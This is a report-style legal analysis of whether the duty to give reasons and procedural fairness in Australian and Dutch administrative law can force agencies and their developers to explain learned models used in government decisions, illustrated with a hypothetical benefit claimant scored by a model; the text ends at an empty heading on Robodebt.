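# Can the legal duty to give reasons make developers explain learned systems? Automated government decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

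## The question and the systems it concerns

Administrative law governs how public agencies use their powers over people, for example when they grant a benefit, cancel a visa or license a business. In Australia and the Netherlands, it can require an agency to give reasons for a decision about someone by stating the facts it found, the evidence it used and the legal grounds for the decision. It can also require the agency to follow a proper process. In Australia, procedural fairness is the common-law duty to give a person a fair hearing by an unbiased decision-maker. In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht, or Awb) contains both a duty of careful preparation and the duty to give reasons.

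Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) point out in *Netherlands*, their survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, that the drafters of the General Administrative Law Act (Awb) mostly had human deciders in mind. Agencies now also rely on learned systems, whose internal rules nobody wrote down. An agency using such a system may not know what drove a particular output, and the developers are best placed to find out. This report asks whether the legal duty to give reasons can make them do so.

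The answer involves three parties: the person who wants to know why a decision was made, the agency that must give reasons, and the developer who builds the model, whether a vendor or the agency's own team. Under general administrative law, the developer owes the person nothing. Someone who loses a benefit can demand reasons from the benefits agency, but not from the company that sold it a scoring model. The agency keeps its duty when it outsources the work. Under Dutch law, Verboeket and van den Brink write, the authority remains ultimately responsible when private parties build the system. Administrative law can therefore put pressure on developers only through the agency, which can instruct its staff or set terms in a vendor's contract.

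How hard it is to get a developer to explain a system depends a lot on who the developer is. For the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch national audit office asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. Of the 287 systems then in use or on trial, the organisations had built 115 entirely themselves, bought 83 and developed 57 together with others. Municipalities buy more of their systems, often because they lack the expertise to build them. An agency can tell its own team to explain a model, but from a vendor it gets only what the contract provides and what the vendor volunteers, and vendors have money at stake. Simon Bush, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association, told the inquiry that produced the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that it would be unfair to open an algorithm to everyone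 after someone had invested tens of billions of dollars in it. Bush was objecting to opening up the largest language models to everyone, which demands far more than explaining one refused claim. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties accepted before the same inquiry that private firms have an interest in keeping their code and models to themselves, but argued that government agencies should meet a higher standard.

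### What reasons are for

Reasons most obviously help a person understand what happened to her, and they also help her decide whether to challenge the decision. A claimant who is told that the agency counted a one-off payment as regular income knows what to dispute, whereas she would have to guess if told only that her application "did not meet the criteria". Australian inquiry participants broadly agreed that people should be able to know that an agency used an automated system, understand the resulting decision, and seek review of it.

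A court also needs reasons, because it can't easily review a decision without them. Verboeket and van den Brink connect this to equality of arms, the principle that both sides of a case need a fair chance to argue it. An automated or partly automated decision has to be understandable and open to review, so that the citizen can make informed use of legal remedies and the administrative court can offer protection.

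Having to give reasons also makes officials more careful, even if nobody reads the reasons. An official who must write down the facts and the legal ground before sending a refusal will sometimes notice that they don't support the refusal. This benefit is easy to lose with a learned system. If the model produces its output first and someone writes a justification afterwards, writing it no longer tests the decision unless the writer can find out what the output was based on.

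That last condition calls for an explanation as distinct from reasons. An explanation is an account of how a model's inputs produced its output, and it is faithful if it describes what drove that output. An agency could have a faithful explanation and still lack a legal ground, or state a good legal ground that had no bearing on what the model did. The Australian Council of Social Service asked the inquiry for reasons that include a "reasonably comprehensible and technically accurate explanation" of the part AI played. Comprehensibility and accuracy can conflict, because an account short enough for a claimant to follow may leave out most of what affected the score.

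### Rule-based systems, learned models and language models

A rule-based system applies steps that people wrote down. The Algemene Rekenkamer's example is a decision tree that follows the statute to work out whether someone is entitled to an allowance. The Australian inquiry used a similar example from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal complaints body: software that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Such systems can be wrong for a great many people at once, as Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme for raising welfare debts was. Their steps may also be secret or badly documented, but someone with access can trace an outcome back to the step that produced it.

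In a learned system, nobody writes the rule for turning inputs into outputs. To build a scoring model, the developer typically collects past cases with known outcomes, such as claims that investigators found either correct or overstated. The developer then picks a general form for the model and runs a fitting procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as that form allows. The model gives a new case a score that reflects how claims with similar recorded features turned out before, which is not a finding about the claimant. The Algemene Rekenkamer warns that such systems are often harder to understand than rule-based ones, so it isn't always clear why they produce a given result.

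Large language models are also learned systems. Their developers fit them to enormous quantities of text to predict what text comes next, and their output is text instead of a score. Professor Jie Lu told the Australian inquiry that a conventional machine-learning model returns the same output for the same input, while a generative model can return something new each time. A language model can also write a paragraph that looks just like a statement of reasons, and that paragraph can read well without being faithful.

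### Deciding, recommending and selecting

The same model can play different parts in a decision. Some systems make the decision themselves, and the output takes effect without an official looking at the case. Dutch agencies that issue decisions in bulk, such as the tax administration and the student finance agency, work this way, mainly with rule-based software. In Australia, automatic decisions cancelled people's income support without any consideration of the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*, a notice published in August 2025 about a Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation. The notice's title, "when the law is changed but the system isn't", suggests that a rule-based system was still running steps written for an older version of the law.

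Other systems make a recommendation to an official, who is free to depart from it and makes the decision. In principle, the official can give reasons for that decision, but an official who always follows the recommendation adds little to it.

Other systems select cases for checking, which is an important use of learned models in Dutch enforcement. The Algemene Rekenkamer describes risk models that use past data to predict violations. Supervisors use them to choose whom to visit, and benefit agencies use them to choose whom to check for fraud. The CIBG, which keeps the Dutch register of health professionals, uses one to select re-registration applications that are more likely to fall short of the legal requirements. The Dutch employee insurance agency UWV instead uses prediction to offer extra help to people who may have no income when their unemployment benefit runs out.

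The duty to give reasons is hard to apply to models that select people for checking. An official bases the decision on what the check finds, so the statement of reasons may never mention the model or why this person was selected and her neighbour was not. A motion by two Dutch members of parliament asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 10 July, two state secretaries said that central government would enter its risk-selection algorithms in a public register by the end of 2026. On telling people individually, in the decision itself, they were still waiting for a study of algorithmic decisions and the Awb.

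### Ms K's claim

Suppose a statute makes a benefit payable to anyone whose average monthly income is under 2,000. The agency uses a model trained on earlier claims to score how likely each new claimant is to be asking for more than she is due. It refuses any claim that scores 0.60 or more.

Ms K applies. Her income varied from month to month, and she moved house. Write A = 1 if a claimant's income varied and B = 1 if she moved, with 0 otherwise. The model is:

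score = 0.20 + 0.10A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

The last term counts only when A and B are both 1. Both are 1 for Ms K, so her score is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the agency refuses her claim.

The legislature chose 2,000, and the agency chose the cut-off of 0.60, which is a written rule applied to the output of a learned model. The fitting procedure produced the four numbers in the formula from old claims, so no official ever decided that moving house should count against a person with an uneven income. The formula also leaves out Ms K's average monthly income, the only thing the statute makes decisive. If she asks why the agency refused her, it can truthfully answer that she scored 0.70, but she can do nothing with that answer.

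The example simplifies real cases in two ways. First, its formula has only two yes-or-no inputs and four numbers, so that anyone can check the arithmetic. Only the very simplest real models can be read this way. One common type adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and a neural network can contain millions of fitted numbers, which would explain nothing if printed out. Even in this example, the 0.30 belongs to neither fact on its own, so it is hard to say how much the move counted. Second, the agency's conduct is starker than what agencies usually report. In a 2018 survey that Verboeket and van den Brink cite, many Dutch authorities stressed that a civil servant always reviews or further investigates what an algorithm flags before anyone takes a decision.

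### How much government uses learned systems

Quick scans by the research organisation TNO found 74 AI applications in Dutch public administration in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024, with municipalities accounting for 39% of those examined. A 2024 inquiry by the Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, covered only central government and counted 433 reported systems: 120 in use, 167 ongoing experiments, 141 that had been ended and 5 whose status was unknown. The TNO and audit office counts overlap and use different methods, so adding them together would be a mistake. The audit office defined AI as software that learns its instructions from data, so its figure is a fair approximation of the number of learned systems.

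Most of those systems are not used in cases like Ms K's. They search documents, transcribe speech or remove names from files. The audit office classed 140 of the 433 as having a direct impact on citizens or businesses, 82 of them in inspection and enforcement. But the 140 include experiments and abandoned projects, so the number of working systems that affect someone's legal position must be much smaller. The organisations supplied all of this information themselves, and the auditors did not check it. Their answers on risk are open to some doubt because organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, as the Netherlands Court of Audit notes in its English summary, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

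Newer Dutch figures show fast growth, mostly in language models. The Digital Government's *Government-wide Monitor on Generative AI* (2025) counted 81 generative applications, up from 8 a year earlier, with 37 already part of standard processes. TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* (2026) reports that agencies use these mainly to search, summarise and translate text, at first for their own staff, but that applications for citizens and businesses are increasing. Individual organisations still run few systems. Of the 21 bodies that answered a survey for the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *AI-Radar 2026* (2026), two-thirds were experimenting with AI, and two-thirds had only one or two applications in operation.

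The public registers are a poor guide to how many learned systems governments use. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed 1,424 entries in 2026, but these include rule-based systems, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers. The *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, central government's annual report on its own operations, lists 8 high-risk AI systems and 160 "impactful" algorithms registered by ministries for 2025, compared with 4 and 89 for 2024. Its text presents the 2025 figures as additions, but its table could equally be showing running totals. Either way, much of the rise probably reflects ministries registering existing systems late, since only 22 of the 433 systems known to the audit office were in the register in 2024.

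The nearest figures for Australia cover all automated decision-making and don't separate learned systems from rule-based ones. A 2024 study cited by the parliamentary inquiry found automated decision-making in every portfolio of the New South Wales government, along with limited use of generative AI and considerable interest in more. At federal level, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025. All 23 had legal authority to automate decisions, according to the OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*. Freedom of information law requires agencies to publish the operational information they use in making decisions. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies (17%) disclosed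 automated decision-making in that information. Outside sources pointed to likely use at another two (9%) that had disclosed nothing. The reviewers could not identify any use at the remaining 17 (74%), but this does not establish that there was none. An Australian in Ms K's position might therefore have trouble finding out that a model had scored her.

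## When Australian law requires reasons and what they must contain

Australian common law gives Ms K no general right to reasons, as the High Court held in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986). Osmond, a New South Wales public servant, missed out on a promotion and appealed to the Board, which dismissed his appeal and refused to give reasons. The state's Court of Appeal held that the Board owed him reasons, but the High Court reversed that ruling.

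One obstacle was the view that fairness concerns what happens before a decision. Chief Justice Gibbs, in a passage quoted by Pittard (2012), doubted that anything officials do after a decision could make it more or less fair. This treats reasons as written after the decision, and it has less force if knowing they must write reasons changes how officials decide. Pittard contrasts the passage with *Phipps v General Medical Council* (2006), in which the English Court of Appeal took a more demanding view. *Reconsidering Osmond*, an article published more than thirty years after the ruling, argues that natural justice (the older name for procedural fairness) gives the High Court a solid basis for changing its position. It presents legal unreasonableness, a ground the Court had widened since the ruling, as a less promising basis.

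The High Court restated the rule in 2013. Moulis Legal's *looking for reason in administrative decisions* notes an exception for "special" circumstances, but a right to reasons more commonly comes from legislation. Parliament can therefore grant the right for some kinds of decision and not others, so Ms K must first find a statute that covers hers.

### The federal statutes

Section 13 of the ADJR Act gives a right to reasons to anyone who could challenge the decision in the federal courts under section 5 of the Act. That person must be "aggrieved", which includes anyone whose interests the decision adversely affects. According to the October 2023 text of the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* on the Federal Register of Legislation, the decision must be administrative in character and, in most cases, made under federal legislation. The person must ask in writing, and someone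 who received the decision in a document has 28 days to do so. The decision-maker then has 28 days to supply a statement. It must contain findings on material questions of fact, identify the evidence or other material that supports them, and state why the decision-maker decided as it did. If the person asks for reasons, the 28-day limit for going to court generally starts on the day she receives the statement.

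The Act excludes many decisions from the duty to give reasons. Schedule 1 removes whole classes of decisions from the Act, including income tax assessments and decisions under the intelligence statutes. Schedule 2 leaves decisions open to challenge but removes the right to reasons under section 13. It covers the issue and cancellation of visas, criminal investigations and prosecutions, and many public service staffing decisions. The tax and visa exclusions matter here because agencies process those cases in bulk and have the most to gain from automating them, although other statutes may require reasons in the same areas. Section 13 also excludes decisions that already came with findings, evidence and reasons. The 2023 text also excluded decisions that carried a right to reasons under the federal tribunal's own statute. The contents list on the Federal Register of Legislation shows that sections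 13 and 13A and Schedule 2 were still in the Act on 29 September 2026.

Section 13 also covers only decisions. Investigations and other preparatory steps count as "conduct", which a person can challenge under section 6, but she can't demand a statement of reasons for it. If an agency used a model to pick Ms K for a fraud check, it would probably owe her no reasons under section 13 for picking her. The Act treats a report or recommendation as a decision only where legislation provides for someone to make it before the final decision, so a score that an agency chose to use on its own initiative wouldn't qualify.

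Many federal statutes contain their own duty to give reasons, as Clayton Utz's *Public Law Essentials* points out, and some specify little about what the reasons should contain. When an Act requires written reasons, whether it calls them "reasons", "grounds" or something else, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires the document also to set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. Section 25D itself gives nobody a right to ask for reasons. The other Act determines who receives them, for which decisions and with what exceptions. If the statute behind Ms K's benefit required only that the agency "notify the claimant of the grounds of refusal", section 25D would require the agency to include its findings and refer to the evidence as well.

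The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 is the most likely source of rights for someone refused a federal benefit. The Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 and can reconsider a decision on its merits where legislation allows. Under the Act as passed (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), anyone whose interests are affected by a reviewable decision may write to ask for a statement of reasons from the decision-maker, who has 28 days to provide it. The decision-maker must refuse if the decision doesn't affect the person's interests, and may refuse if the person already has a statement or asks more than 28 days after receiving the decision in a document. The Attorney-General can certify that disclosing particular information would harm the public interest, for example by prejudicing security or revealing Cabinet deliberations. If the person thinks the statement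 is inadequate, the Tribunal checks it for the same three elements that the ADJR Act requires.

Once a claimant applies for review, section 23 requires the decision-maker to send the Tribunal a statement of reasons within 28 days, even if she never asked for one, as Hall & Wilcox's *General conduct and procedure in the Administrative Review Tribunal* explains. All of these are default rules, which legislation on a particular benefit can add to or replace. Parliament has amended the Act several times since 2024, according to the Federal Register of Legislation, and more changes may follow. In July, Neilson (2026) reported in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* that the Law Council wants any further reform to treat procedural fairness as at least as important as efficiency.

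These are federal rules. If a state agency had refused Ms K, she would need a state statute.

### What a vendor can keep out of the statement

Section 13A of the ADJR Act helps vendors. It lets the decision-maker leave information about the business affairs of anyone other than the person asking out of a statement of reasons, if someone supplied the information in confidence or if publishing it would reveal a trade secret. If the statement would be false or misleading without that information, section 13 doesn't require the decision-maker to give one, only to notify the person and say why.

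Suppose a company built the model that scored Ms K and regards the numbers in the formula as a trade secret. The agency could tell her that it used a model and leave the numbers out. If the omission would make the statement of reasons misleading, the agency could decline to give her a statement at all. The company may not need to show that the numbers are a trade secret, because supplying them in confidence is enough, and a vendor can write confidentiality into its contract. By agreeing to a broad confidentiality clause, the agency's negotiators may therefore also release it from part of its duty to give reasons.

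Still, the section only allows an agency to leave the information out. An agency that has kept the right to disclose the information can include it, and a court can still order the agency to produce documents or give evidence. The exemption would be harder to use for a system built by an agency's own team, because a benefit agency's scoring rules are difficult to describe as anyone's business affairs.

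The Tribunal's Act has no express exemption for trade secrets. It allows the decision-maker to remove "information that concerns another person", and to refuse to provide the statement if removal isn't reasonably practicable. Federal statutes ordinarily count a company as a person, so a vendor could argue that the design of its model is information that concerns the vendor. The provision may be better read as protecting only people who appear in the claimant's file, such as a former partner, but its wording isn't limited to them.

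### The actual path of reasoning

A statute may require "reasons" without specifying how much detail is enough. The leading authority on this question is *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013). Kocak hurt his neck at work in October 1996 and later sought compensation. A court referred medical questions to a Medical Panel, a group of doctors who give binding opinions under Victoria's workers' compensation statute. The Panel concluded that Kocak had suffered a soft tissue injury, since resolved, and that his present neck condition was unrelated to it. A neurosurgeon Kocak had engaged thought the 1996 incident might have injured his spine. The Panel's statement of reasons listed the medical reports it had considered but did not explain why the Panel disagreed with the neurosurgeon's.

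Victoria's Court of Appeal thought the Panel should have explained why it rejected the competing opinions, much as a judge would. The High Court of Australia disagreed. It held that the statement must explain "the actual path of reasoning" by which the Panel reached its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the opinion involves an error of law. The Panel did not have to explain why it had not reached some other opinion. The Court reasoned that this much detail was needed to stop errors of law from going unchecked, and that requiring more would take an expert body extra time and money for no additional legal benefit.

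An agency's statement of reasons can therefore be fairly short, but it must give the actual reasons for the decision, not a good justification that played no part in it. The High Court also accepted that a judge may sometimes infer, from the question and the other material in the case, that the decision-maker took steps the written statement leaves out. The court did not draw that inference about Kocak's Panel.

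The Court tied these conclusions to one section of one Victorian Act. It started from the position that Australia has no free-standing common-law duty to give reasons, so the content of any duty depends on the statute that creates it. It found general remarks about the benefits of reasons, such as intellectual discipline or public confidence, of limited use. *Legal update no. 200*, from the federal government's lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor, emphasises the same points. An agency could therefore argue that *Wingfoot* governs Victorian medical panels and little else.

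That argument is only partly right. The requirement to state the actual path of reasoning came from the ordinary idea that the reasons for an opinion are those that led someone to form it. Section 13 and the Tribunal's Act also require "the reasons for the decision", and it would be strange if that allowed an official to give reasons other than those that led to the decision. Courts have already applied the standard beyond Victoria's panels. The law firm McCabes describes a case in which an insurer challenged a review panel's finding that a motor accident had torn a claimant's lumbar disc cartilage. Justice Adamson of the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, partly because the panel had not set out the path of reasoning that led to that finding.

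Kocak's standard of detail is harder to apply to federal decisions. The High Court took the error-of-law test from an older Victorian statute on reasons, whereas the federal statutes expressly require findings of fact and references to evidence. A federal statement may therefore have to contain more than the Panel's did in Kocak. The Panel was also free to leave out competing opinions because its job was to apply its own medical expertise, not to choose between the parties' arguments. A benefits official has to apply a legal test to a claimant's evidence, so an official who refuses a claim despite payslips showing a low income can't so easily leave the payslips out of the reasons.

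Both panels consisted of people. When Victoria decided that medical panels should provide reasons without being asked, it acted on a report which noted that a panel giving an opinion would already have formulated its reasons. Writing them down then takes little extra work. An agency that receives a score from a model has a harder task, since it may have no reasons for the score until someone looks for them. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) also leaves it uncertain whether an output that no official has considered is a decision at all, although that case concerned a letter produced from a computer template, not by a learned system.

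### A statement for Ms K

Assume that Ms K can take her refusal to the Tribunal, that no special rule displaces the ordinary duty, and that she asks for reasons in time. An honest statement could be short:

> The agency refused your claim. It found from your claim form that your income varied from month to month and that you had moved house. A model fitted to earlier claims used these two facts to give your claim a score of 0.70. The agency refuses every claim that scores 0.60 or more. It did not calculate your average monthly income.

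The table compares what the model can contribute to each required element with what the income test needs.

| Element | What the model can contribute | What the income test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on material questions of fact | Nothing new: the two facts were inputs from the claim form | A finding of Ms K's average monthly income |
| Evidence or other material | The score of 0.70 | Payslips, bank records or other evidence of what she earned |
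| Reasons for the decision | The score reached the cut-off of 0.60 | Whether the average is under 2,000, and what the statute therefore requires |

The model leaves most of the right-hand column empty. The score is at best "other material", and it is weak evidence of Ms K's income because someone can overstate a claim and still earn less than 2,000 a month. Reaching the cut-off does not connect her case to the statute either, because the legislature never made the benefit depend on a score.

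Suppose the statute averages income over the six months before the claim, and Ms K's payslips show 2,600, 1,200, 1,900, 2,400, 1,300 and 1,700. The total is 11,100 and the average is 1,850, so she meets the test. An official who filled in the right-hand column while preparing the statement would discover that the refusal was wrong. The duty to give reasons is supposed to make officials check their decisions in this way, but here the check happens only after the refusal, and only because Ms K asked for reasons.

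If her average had been 2,100, the official might be tempted to write that the agency refused the claim because her income was too high. That would be a good legal ground, supported by the figures, but it wouldn't be how the agency reached the refusal, since nobody had calculated the average at the time. Under *Wingfoot* the honest course is to say how the agency made the original decision, or to make a new decision on the income evidence and give reasons for that one. A language model asked to draft the statement from Ms K's file could easily write the same thing, because refusal letters usually contain a paragraph about excess income.

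The honest version would badly damage the agency's case in court. Under the ADJR Act, a person can challenge a decision because the decision-maker considered something irrelevant or ignored something relevant, and in this statement the agency comes close to admitting both. Even if the agency left out the last sentence, the missing finding would count against it. In *Minister for Immigration v Yusuf* (2001), the High Court held that a tribunal with a similar duty had to set out the findings it had itself considered material, and that a court could draw an inference from what was absent. A judge who found nothing about average income in Ms K's statement could conclude that the agency had never treated it as important.

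But nobody in this example has had to ask the developer anything. The official can write the honest statement knowing only the inputs, the score and the cut-off. A judge can see the legal error without knowing how two facts became 0.70, and the Tribunal could work out the average itself. The worse the agency's use of a model fits the statute, the less anyone needs an explanation of the model to overturn the decision.

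### When the score is part of the evidence

The developer's knowledge becomes more important when an agency uses a model sensibly. Suppose payslips for two of the six months are missing, and Ms K says she earned almost nothing in those months. An official sees the score of 0.70, doubts her account and finds that her average was at least 2,000. The statement now contains the right finding and applies the right test, but the finding depends partly on the score. The question is then how far back the actual path of reasoning goes.

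The agency would argue that its explanation can stop at the score, because the official did the reasoning and had only the number 0.70. Decision-makers often rely on instruments they can't explain, and nobody expected the Panel in Kocak to describe how an MRI scanner turns signals into an image. The High Court also allowed the Panel to leave some of its findings implicit.

Ms K can reasonably reply that a court must be able to see whether the decision involves an error of law. If the official doubted her because of the score, and the score was high because she had moved house, then moving house helped defeat her claim. A judge can't ask whether that was a lawful consideration if the statement mentions only the number. An agency could also easily avoid the duty if it could answer every request by pointing to a recommendation. The MRI comparison doesn't help the agency much, because a scan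 shows the patient's own neck, whereas the score reflects how past claims with similar features turned out.

Her reply seems stronger where the inputs could be legally irrelevant, though it wouldn't entitle her to everything about the model. She needs to know which facts raised the score by enough to matter, but not the training data or the fitting procedure. With an uneven income alone she would have scored 0.30, and she would have scored the same with a house move alone. Together they produced 0.70 only because the model adds an extra 0.30 when both are present. A statement that listed the two facts separately would be accurate, but it would omit the combined effect that took her past the cut-off. An official could work out that effect by hand for this formula, but for a model made of hundreds of decision trees the agency would need help from whoever built it, and it has 28 days under the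 statutes.

A bill before the federal parliament would make the duty more explicit. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member, introduced it in September and wants one standard for the whole of government, with human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, federal agencies would have to explain significant automated decisions to the people affected. Bills from independents seldom pass, and this one would place its duties on agencies, which would still have to get the explanation from the developer.

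## Procedural fairness and the authority to automate in Australia

Ms K gets a statement of reasons only after the refusal, and only if she asks for it. Procedural fairness applies earlier. Before an agency decides against someone, it must usually tell them what counts against them and let them respond, even if they don't ask. Australian courts read this duty into most statutory powers that affect people's rights or interests, unless Parliament has clearly excluded or limited it.

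### The hearing rule

The leading case concerned a decision to deport Mr Kioa and his family to Tonga. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' case note *Kioa v West* (1985), the grounds were that he had changed his address without telling the immigration department and had dealings with Tongans who were in Australia illegally. The High Court held that the department had acted unfairly by letting him make submissions without telling him about these allegations.

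Courts still use Justice Brennan's statement in *Kioa v West* that, before deciding, an official must let a person answer any unfavourable information that is "credible, relevant and significant" to the outcome. Brennan added that an official can't avoid this duty by trying to put the information out of mind, because it may cause unconscious prejudice. The High Court took the same view in *Applicant VEAL v Minister for Immigration* (2005). A tribunal had received a letter making allegations against a man who sought refugee status, and said it gave the letter no weight. The Court held that the tribunal should have told him the substance of the allegations, although it could keep the letter and its author's name confidential.

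Information can be adverse to a person without accusing them of wrongdoing. In *Saeed v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, published by vLex, an official had learned that no women worked in the kitchen where a visa applicant claimed to have been a cook. The High Court held that fairness required giving her a chance to comment, because the information supported an inference that an essential part of her case was false.

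### What the agency would have to show Ms K

No Australian court seems to have decided whether a learned model's output counts as adverse information, so the answer has to come from cases about letters, informants and officials' own views. Suppose an official is about to refuse Ms K's claim because of her score of 0.70.

Ms K supplied both inputs on the claim form. An agency doesn't normally have to repeat a person's own information to her, but she has no way of knowing that these facts count against her. Under *Commissioner for ACT Revenue v Alphaone* (1994), a Federal Court decision that the High Court later endorsed, a decision-maker must point out a critical issue that isn't apparent from the statute or the nature of the decision. Nothing about a test of average monthly income suggests that moving house matters. If the agency had taken the move from another department's records, she would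 also need a chance to correct those records.

*Alphaone* also provides the agency's best argument for withholding the score. Decision-makers need not reveal their mental processes or provisional views, and the agency could call 0.70 a provisional view of the claim. That argument is hard to accept when software produced the number and the official merely received it. If no official looked at the case, the score can't have been anyone's provisional view. An investigator's report that Ms K was probably overstating her claim would be information rather than a provisional view, and the score serves the same purpose. Nor could the official avoid disclosure by claiming to have ignored the score, since the High Court rejected that answer in *VEAL*.

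It is less clear whether the agency must disclose the model's general tendencies. In old claims, people with uneven incomes who had also moved house more often asked for too much, and this pattern counts against Ms K. Section 57 of the Migration Act, which governs many visa decisions, exempts officials from disclosing information that is only about a class of people to which the applicant belongs. Ms K's agency has no such exemption unless its own statute contains one, and a pattern in old claims can be credible, relevant and significant. She needs at least the gist of it to argue that it doesn't fit her. A court would probably be less willing to make the agency volunteer the model's error rate, because the error rate would help her attack the score and isn't adverse to her.

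Migration law also offers a template for what to tell her. Section 359A of the Migration Act, as a legal guide published on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know (2025) explains, requires the tribunal to give "clear particulars" of adverse information. The tribunal must also do what it reasonably can to make the applicant understand why the information matters and what will follow if the tribunal relies on it. A notice to Ms K along these lines might read:

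> We are considering refusing your claim. A model fitted to past claims gave it a score of 0.70, and we refuse claims that score 0.60 or more. You reported an uneven income and a change of address. Either fact alone would have given a score of 0.30, but the model adds more when both are present, because past claimants with both were more often asking for too much. Please correct anything that is wrong and send evidence of your income before we decide.

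If the "move" was only a corrected flat number, Ms K could now say so, and her score would fall to 0.30. She could also send payslips showing her average was 1,850, which should settle the matter regardless of the model's output.

Where the agency needs the developer's help to describe such combined effects, the hearing rule is more demanding than the duty to give reasons, because the agency would have to send a notice to everyone it was inclined to refuse, and do so before refusing them. Referring each case to the vendor would hardly be practical, so the agency would need a model that came with a way of explaining individual scores. A vendor's trade secrets might not be much of an obstacle, since *VEAL* separates the substance of adverse information from its confidential source. But the agency could avoid the problem by asking high scorers for payslips and having officials who never saw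 the scores decide the claims on that evidence. This would probably be better for Ms K and would put no pressure on the developer.

### When nobody has reached a conclusion

All this assumes that the agency has made, or is about to make, a decision. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) casts some doubt on whether an outcome produced by software counts as a decision, although the case did not involve a learned system.

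Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, which he had asked it to cancel. An officer entered information into a template for bulk letters and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the Tax Office agreed to accept payment by 30 January 2015 of $839,115.43, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Mr Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The Tax Office then maintained that it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and it eventually cancelled only part of it.

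All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still found for the Tax Office. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

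Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that automated systems were already making complex decisions without human mental processes, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand its action as a decision. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown its letter by pointing to what its officer privately thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

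Read literally, the majority's test would not treat a fully automated refusal of Ms K's claim as a decision, because nobody reached a conclusion about it. The agency could then argue that she has nothing to challenge under section 5 of the ADJR Act and no right to reasons under section 13. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes this as a gap between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work.

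But if that argument is right, the agency has not decided Ms K's claim, and section 7 of the ADJR Act allows a challenge to a failure to decide. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every issue. They distinguished earlier cases about whether review legislation covered an outcome, so a later court could still treat an automated refusal as reviewable.

The majority's test may be more dangerous for people who are told of a favourable outcome. Suppose the software had approved Ms K's claim in June, she had spent the money, and the agency had then announced in September that no official had ever considered her entitlement. That is close to what happened to Mr Pintarich.

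### Authority to automate

Parliament usually gives a power to an office-holder, such as the secretary of a department, who may be able to delegate it to other officials. Software isn't an official, so it can make the decision only if a statute allows it to. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation drafted, requires "express legislative authority" whenever the system itself makes a decision under legislation. The note doesn't state official policy or cover all the law, but the Office drafts the federal government's bills.

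Under the note, the legislation must also make a particular office-holder ultimately responsible, typically by providing that a decision made by the system "is taken to be made by" that person. This deals with *Pintarich*, since the law now treats the output as somebody's decision, but it doesn't supply any reasoning. Huggins cites an argument by the legal scholar Will Bateman that reasons must come from whoever actually exercised the power, not from a lawyer or a public relations expert writing afterwards. If an automated system refuses Ms K, the secretary may have to give her reasons for a conclusion the secretary never reached. With a learned system, finding those reasons may require the developer's help.

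Parliamentary Counsel separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgement. Its examples of judgement include whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts, and whether to start an investigation. An agency should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before seeking authority to automate decisions that require judgement. Senate committees will also check whether the system might "fetter" a discretion, which means applying fixed criteria inflexibly where the law requires attention to the individual case.

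Suppose Ms K's statute also let the agency pay people over the income limit in special circumstances. A model fitted to past grants could predict what officials usually did for people with similar files. It could not account for a circumstance that its inputs don't record, and circumstances may well be special because they are rare. Officials following a policy can be just as rigid, but they can also read a letter that doesn't fit the policy and make an exception. A fixed cut-off allows no exceptions unless someone reviews the case.

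The November 2025 version of the guidance was more specific about such decisions. It suggested that an agency might need to list the circumstances in which the usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied. This turns part of a judgement into rules that a committee can read, which suits rule-based software, but a learned system uses fitted numbers instead of such a list. The earlier version also recommended a duty to tell people that a system had made their decision, and described a power for the responsible person to substitute a better decision. The March 2026 version cut these passages. It says drafters should expect transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the details.

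Even express authority to automate would not make the refusal in Ms K's case valid, because a statute that lets software apply an income test does not let it apply a different test. An official could not validly refuse Ms K for scoring 0.70 either, and under the November guidance, whoever arranges for the system should take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a person could validly make.

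### Robodebt

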